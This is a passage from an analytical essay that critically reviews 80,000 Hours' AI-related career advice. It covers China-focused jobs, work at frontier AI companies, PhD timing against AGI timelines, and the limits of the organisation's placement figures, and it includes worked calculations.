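| Researcher on long-term governance or on cooperation | Mostly outside China | Citizenship rarely matters |
| Translator or publishing adviser | Either | Chinese and English; citizenship rarely matters |
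| China analyst at a think tank | US or UK | Chinese helps; a few US jobs need a clearance, and so US citizenship |
| Policy adviser at a Western AI company | US or UK | A background in China may help someone create such a job |

The older version sorted jobs by citizenship and listed technical work in Chinese laboratories as most suitable for people of Chinese nationality or heritage. 80,000 Hours has since softened this, partly because China introduced a more flexible visa for foreign scientists and engineers in October 2025. Language is still a big obstacle. In its 2018 guide to China careers, 80,000 Hours estimated that an English speaker who studies well needs 6 to 18 months full-time to hold a conversation, and at least several years to write Chinese for business.

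80,000 Hours has not investigated China-focused jobs in Western governments or technology policy jobs in the Chinese government. These jobs might offer the most influence, because the people in them would negotiate any formal agreement.

### How ties to one country close jobs in the other

According to the 2018 guide, people who want to understand China probably need to live there for at least a year. But 80,000 Hours has heard that a background in China, and possibly even a visit, could exclude someone from some Western government jobs. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that a long stay, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get a US security clearance. The US also restricts trade with several Chinese organisations that do relevant work, including Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of AI. Working at one of them might make it harder to get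 a clearance later or to work with American partners.

People can also lose opportunities in China. Studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify them from certain public sector jobs, such as some police posts. In 2021 China imposed sanctions on the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, after Western governments sanctioned Chinese officials.

One exception is Matthew Pottinger, who reported from Beijing for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* between 1998 and 2005 and later became US deputy national security adviser. But he worked for foreign news organisations, which 80,000 Hours thinks does less damage than a job linked to the Chinese government, and US-China relations were better then. 80,000 Hours recommends that anyone who may want a security clearance ask people in the relevant organisations before moving to China.

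Work with China also has its own dangers. A safety researcher at a Chinese AI company might mostly help it build stronger systems faster, and a compromise that looks useful might enable harmful uses of AI. 80,000 Hours particularly warns against acting alone, because one person's mistake could set back everybody in the field. In 2018 it also advised against mass outreach in China, because first impressions last and the damage is nearly irreversible if the authorities blacklist an organisation. Translation could also go wrong, since one possible Chinese term for "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game.

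### Are there really fewer than 100 people?

80,000 Hours argues that this work is highly neglected. It guesses that fewer than 1,000 people work full time on AI governance worldwide, and that under 10% of them are trying to improve coordination between China and the West, which would mean fewer than 100 people.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are weak. The share comes from an October 2021 count, when 3 of the 60 staff at two Western organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, worked on China. That is 5%, which would give at most 50 people. 80,000 Hours rounded the share up to "less than 10%" and then wrote that "only around 100 people" did this work, treating an upper limit as an estimate. The 60 staff were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

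The figure is also five years old. If the governance field had grown to 4,000 people and 5% of them still did this work, there would now be 200 people doing it. One more person would increase that group by 0.5%, compared with 2% for a group of 50.

A small workforce can also mean there are few jobs. 80,000 Hours is unsure how many China specialists the long-term research groups can employ, doesn't know how many jobs at Western companies involve China, and thinks full-time translation work on AI safety could be hard to find. If organisations aren't hiring, one more qualified applicant adds little, even if the problem is very neglected.

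### Four conditions for a large impact

Even someone who gets a job may not achieve much. 80,000 Hours lists four conditions for a very large impact and says that people in US AI policy face similar ones. The person must be able to influence key decisions when they come up, and must have the judgement and expertise to improve them. Advanced AI must turn out to have major benefits or dangers. Coordination must be achievable, but not so easy that it would happen anyway. Because all four must hold, 80,000 Hours expects the median person to have little impact, but it recommends the path because the expected impact is high.

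Some invented probabilities show how far this reasoning goes. Let the chance of being in the right position be 20%, of having good enough judgement 60%, of AI mattering that much 80%, and of coordination being achievable but not automatic 40%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0384, or about 4%.

If success is worth 1,000 units of good and anything else is worth nothing, the median outcome is zero and the expected impact is about 38 units.

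The conclusion about the median is solid. The four conditions can't be more likely to hold together than the least likely one is alone, so if any one of them has less than an even chance, a large impact is unlikely. This is true even if the conditions aren't independent, and it hardly matters whether the other guesses are right. But the conclusion assumes that partial success is worth little, which 80,000 Hours doesn't show. Someone who improves one company's safety testing might do a moderate amount of good without any international agreement.

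The claim that expected impact is high is less secure. It depends on how much good success would do, and 80,000 Hours gives no figure for that. The calculation also treats every failure as harmless, which contradicts 80,000 Hours' own warnings. A person with influence and bad judgement could make things worse. With the same invented numbers, the chance that the other three conditions hold but judgement fails is

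0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0256.

If this kind of failure does 1,000 units of harm, the expected impact falls by about 26 units, to about 13. A job that reliably did 20 units of good would therefore have less expected impact than this path in the first calculation but more in the second. If the chance of good judgement were 50%, the expected impact would be zero regardless of the stakes.

80,000 Hours also recommends the path because it leaves people with good backup options, since Western organisations want expertise on China for many purposes besides AI. This is more reassuring for someone who would be happy in research, business or journalism than for someone whose backup is a government job that requires a clearance.

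## Three disputed questions: AI company jobs, training first, and whether the advice works

Many of the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends in technical research, policy and security are at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are also building the systems it worries about. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), its review of working for these employers, has the recommendation label "it's complicated". The review gives no clear verdict despite having in-depth status and drawing on three surveys of people the organisation considers experts.

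### Jobs at frontier AI companies

The argument against working at the leading AI companies is that they are trying to build very powerful general AI, competition makes them hurry, and nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe. Nearly every job at these companies, including jobs in sales and recruitment, helps build this AI sooner and leaves everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that would transform society.

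80,000 Hours makes an exception for jobs that directly address the danger. These include alignment and interpretability research, some governance work, writing the company's policies on when a new model is safe to release, and protecting model weights. People inside a company get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators, and 80,000 Hours thinks they can reduce the risk even if their employer increases it. It advises against the other jobs unless the reader trusts the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about the company's success.

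Safety research can also speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This made models easier to control, but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree about which research does.

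In 2024 it also thought that engineers who trained ever larger models did more harm than those who worked on models after their main training, because training larger models sped up progress the most. That distinction is now much less reliable, and an engineer who uses it could easily pick the wrong job. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* attributes recent progress partly to teaching models to reason through reinforcement learning and to turning them into agents, and developers do much of this work after the main training.

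80,000 Hours disputes the common defence of these jobs that somebody else would do the work anyway. A company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up. Someone who is 20% more productive than the runner-up adds a fifth of a job's worth of harm by taking the job. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case a recruit adds to the staff instead of taking another candidate's place.

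Another defence is that a few years of slightly harmful work could prepare someone to do more good later. One expert told 80,000 Hours that about 6,000 authors attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the effort, while the experience might produce a future leader in AI safety. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule out this reasoning, but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical acts. Its page *Our mistakes* describes a similar case from before 2019, when one of its advisers was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person who took the advice published the research to advance their career and later regretted it, because it might help somebody develop dangerous technology.

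This is in some tension with the technical research review, in which 80,000 Hours suggests learning machine-learning engineering at a leading AI company. In the company review, it advises against taking an ordinary engineering job at one. The software engineer from the earlier example could avoid the problem by learning at a company that uses AI in medicine, which 80,000 Hours lists as an alternative, though she would see less of the most advanced models.

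Readers with a job offer also have to judge the company. Protecting model weights is probably useful at any company, but doing communications for a reckless one isn't. 80,000 Hours suggests looking at what a company spends money on and which deals it signs rather than relying on its employees' opinions, because most staff already believe in its decisions. It also recommends that readers keep savings and friends outside the company so that they can leave, since pay often rewards people for staying and colleagues influence each other's opinions. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety work.

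The advice has become more cautious. When 80,000 Hours and Koehler posted the new version in August 2024, they said the events of the previous year had made them more concerned. In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that "many" roles could do a lot to reduce risk, and listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as an advantage. It now says "some" roles could, and that hopes of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join.

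Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, took one of the more defensible jobs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced he was leaving the grantmaker after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that describes how it should behave. He had led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, so he easily passes 80,000 Hours' test of understanding the risks. But a well-behaved model is also a better product, so his work could speed up progress, as human feedback did.

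In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) criticises effective altruists for becoming too close to the AI industry and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. The second criticism has little to do with the career reviews, since most of the jobs they recommend are meant to keep people in control, but the first is relevant to them. Carlsmith's former employer, now called Coefficient Giving, is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Its cofounder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this only in a footnote about an article by Karnofsky. In the same review, it describes several specific concerns about OpenAI and none about Anthropic, and cites a comparison by AI Lab Watch that ranked Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks.

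This connection doesn't show that the advice is biased. The events at OpenAI happened, including the 2024 resignations of senior safety staff, and a recruiter for Anthropic would be unlikely to tell people to avoid most of its jobs. But readers choosing between Anthropic and a government institute should know about the connection before they read the comparison.

### Training first or starting now

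80,000 Hours argues that the decision to do a PhD, which takes four to six years, doesn't depend much on timelines, even though it thinks AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s. It expects people to gain more from a path that suits them than they lose through the delay, and it thinks uncertainty about when the transformation will happen makes the delay less harmful on average. It adds that PhD students can do useful research, and can drop out if they learn that there is less time than they thought.

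The dates matter more than this suggests. Suppose somebody can either start a safety job in 2027 or do a five-year PhD first and start in 2032, and that this kind of work stops mattering in some later year. The table shows how much more productive the PhD would have to make them for the two choices to be equally valuable.

| Work stops mattering in | Years in a job, without and with the PhD | If the PhD research is worth nothing | If it is worth half as much as the job |
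|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 18 and 13 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2040 | 13 and 8 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 2035 | 8 and 3 | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |

80,000 Hours is right if the end date is in the 2040s, because a PhD then needs to help only a little. If the end date is 2035, a PhD has to help enormously unless the research is valuable in itself. The end date makes no difference if the research is as useful as the job would have been. The case for a PhD therefore depends mainly on students finding a good topic and supervisor, which 80,000 Hours also tells them is hard to judge in advance.

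This argument was easier to accept in 2023. A student who started then would finish around 2028, more than a decade before the end of the 2030s. A student who starts in 2027 will finish around 2032, and 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

80,000 Hours puts more emphasis on speed in its AGI guide. It argues that computing power and the research workforce can't keep growing at the current pace beyond roughly 2028 to 2032, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows a lot. It advises people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. It says most beginners should expect to need one to three years to learn a skill.

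The guide still allows for training, because 80,000 Hours expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives. It therefore tells readers to plan for a period of 4 to 15 years, and says that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. Over *N* years, a reader who trains first does the equivalent of 1.3 × (*N* − 1) years of work, compared with *N* without training, so training produces more work if *N* is more than about 4.3. The result is a slight loss over four years and a gain of about 21% over 15.

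Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios for AI progress in a May 2026 interview on the organization's podcast. In the fast scenario, AI can do AI research by itself within a couple of years, as many people at the frontier companies expect, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the medium one, automated research doesn't arrive until the early 2030s because of bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power. In the slow one, the current approach becomes too expensive to scale up and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

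Some people think everyone should act as if the fast scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would count for more. Todd replied that the right choice depends on how much more a person could do later. Somebody starting college now might not have graduated by 2029, while somebody who had spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. He suggested that young people should generally focus on the medium scenario and that established people can focus on the fast one.

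An example with invented probabilities shows why career stage matters. Suppose the fast scenario has a 30% chance and the medium one 40%. A student who would be ten times as useful in the medium scenario should prepare for that one unless the same help is worth over 13 times as much in the fast one (0.4 × 10 ÷ 0.3). For a senior official who would become only 1.5 times as useful, the threshold is twice as much.

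But Todd's example doesn't fit his dates. A student who graduates in 2030 can't have ten years' experience by the early 2030s. She might have three or four years, and if that made her three times as useful instead of ten times, the figure of 13 would fall to 4. Long preparation therefore makes most sense in the slow scenario.

The positions of 80,000 Hours are mostly consistent. AI could transform society by the end of the 2030s, and there could also be a worrying chance that it does so by 2030. Throughout, 80,000 Hours tells people with the right skills to apply now. The exception is its advice to people who want to lead research. In the technical research review, it calls a PhD practically the default for them, but in the AGI guide it suggests that beginners train for one to three years and mentions a master's degree, not a doctorate. The PhD advice is older and needs revising. Until then,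 a prospective student could ask whether her first two years of research would be worth doing even if she never finished the degree.

80,000 Hours has had trouble with this subject before. In 2017 it found that some readers had taken its advice on career capital as a reason to go into consulting or software engineering, though it thought most of them should enter a priority path directly or go to graduate school. It also says it took too long to find out how able an AI safety researcher needs to be. In early 2018, experts told it that researchers should be able to get into one of the top three or so machine-learning PhD programmes. It later settled on the top ten but was still unsure. Meanwhile, some people it had advised in 2017 were following older recommendations.

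Todd believes that people can move into the field in about three months by taking an introductory course, asking people at organisations they like how they could help, applying for jobs and fellowships, and completing a small project to show employers. That is a fair estimate of how long it takes to try, but he also warns that many of these jobs attract many applicants for each place, and that people who get no offers should spend a year or two learning a useful skill.

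### Will AI take these jobs first?

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Todd for 80,000 Hours, asked whether AI would automate research and engineering early, making them a bad choice for anyone who wants a secure job. Todd answered that automating part of a job often makes the rest more valuable. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose for another 20 years, until customers began to bank on their phones. Software engineers may be early in the same pattern. Some now manage ten AI agents each and feel busier, because the agents write more code than people can check.

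He advised people to do whatever is most valuable at the time and switch later. He also thought job security matters less to people who mainly want to have an impact, since they mostly need to be useful until the transition to AGI is over.

But Todd himself pointed out that if the share of a job AI can do grows eightfold each year, it goes from 0.5% to 4% and then 32%, and the year after that AI can do nearly everything. The tellers had decades, but at this rate a worker would have about two years between noticing that AI helps a little and finding that it can do almost the whole job. Todd also expects many organisations to employ fewer junior staff, which would be bad for beginners because people usually learn to check work by first doing it themselves. His answer is convincing for an experienced engineer, but less so for a student three years away from her first job.

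### What the placement figures measure

80,000 Hours publishes figures on outcomes, but readers can learn little from them about its career reviews. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports a survey of 91 organisations about its job board, which found around 181 new placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who applied through the board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. The median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, but the board was sending more weak applicants than before.

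A fifth of top candidates is impressive for one website, but people can use the job board without reading a review, and some of the 181 would have found the same vacancy elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' placement counts also include fellowships, contract work and volunteering. About half the organisations gave no usable answer, and those that like the board may have been more willing to give one. Placement counts also leave out some of the reviews' best results, such as a reader deciding not to take a harmful job at an AI company.

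Older figures have similar limits. 80,000 Hours (2025) knew of 142 people who had found positions through its job board in 2024, when the board listed 5,498 vacancies. It thought the true number might be up to three times as high, which would mean about 430 placements, or 8% of the vacancies.

The headhunting figures are more informative, because 80,000 Hours tried to estimate its own effect. From 2023 to mid-2025, it ran 491 searches on behalf of employers and learned of 24 hires that they had influenced to some degree, or about one for every 20 searches. In August 2026, it wrote that roughly half the people eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database.

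Surveys of users give more favorable results. In a survey by 80,000 Hours (2014), 66 of 205 people, or 32%, said the organization had caused them to change their career plans significantly. In its 2022 user survey, 61% named 80,000 Hours as the effective altruism resource that had influenced their careers most. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, 34% listed it among the biggest influences on their ability to do good. These people were already users of 80,000 Hours or members of the movement it belongs to, so the surveys missed most readers who tried the advice and gave up.

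People also tend to give too much credit when asked a simple question. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy followed up some of the top career changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some people then described a much smaller role for it. 80,000 Hours reports that Cotra estimated it had overstated its impact on the career changes it tracked by a factor of two. Halving the 181 placements would leave about 90, but that is only a guess, because Cotra studied career changes rather than job adverts.

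80,000 Hours deserves credit for publishing this, and it still publishes some unwelcome results. In 2025 it reported that it had spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on online adverts and YouTube sponsorships, and that they weren't attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It also admitted that a longer review would have been less positive. The newest entries on its list of mistakes concern 2021 and 2022, before most of the current AI advice existed.

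### Many applicants for few jobs

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) complained that the organisation calls for more people to work on neglected problems while every vacancy seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that many of these applicants lack the skills or background knowledge the job needs, and that organisations often don't have enough managers to take on more staff. Nick answered that in that case the shortage is of managers and training, which funders should pay for.

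Another reader compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Someone else doubted that 80,000 Hours could give a blunter warning without discouraging the few people employers most need.

Barnes is right that a field can need more people and still have few jobs, but that means an individual can learn very little from the field's needs. 80,000 Hours' formula for comparing problems measures the good done by an extra worker, and an applicant may never become one. Someone with a 2% chance of getting a job, who would do it 20% better than the runner-up, adds 0.004 of a worker on average. A manager who enables a team to hire three more people adds about three. Calling for more people is therefore good advice for experienced managers, but it could mislead many of 80,000 Hours' roughly 500,000 newsletter subscribers, because the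 organisation counts only hundreds of suitable jobs in AI.

One commenter under Nick's post overstated the case in claiming that the best applicant would hardly be any worse if only a tenth as many people applied. If ability follows a normal distribution and employers judge it perfectly, the best of 300 applicants will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations better than the best of 30. The gap shrinks if employers judge badly, as the commenter thought they did, but every extra applicant still spends the same time on forms and tests.

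80,000 Hours also tends to send people to employers it already knows, since it can't recommend one it has never looked into. In 2019 it concluded that it hadn't made clear enough that high-impact jobs exist outside effective altruism organisations, and it added many of them to its job board. Barnes now says it mostly doesn't highlight effective altruism employers in its top career review. Its turn towards AGI has also narrowed its view. In 2025 it said it would spend less time on areas such as global health and might miss less established organisations there. Within AI, the alternatives it suggests to frontier companies, such as METR, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute, are well known in the field, so many other readers will apply to them too.

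One parent who replied to Nick had small children, a demanding job, little time to apply for others and no degree from a top university. The parent wanted to know if employers could fill every post with recent graduates of elite colleges. Employers could answer this by stating in each advert how many people applied last time and what experience the successful candidate had. Todd suggests that people who can't change jobs donate, explain AI risk to others or help build political support for a pause in AI development. The parent already donated, but wondered whether the amount was large enough to matter.
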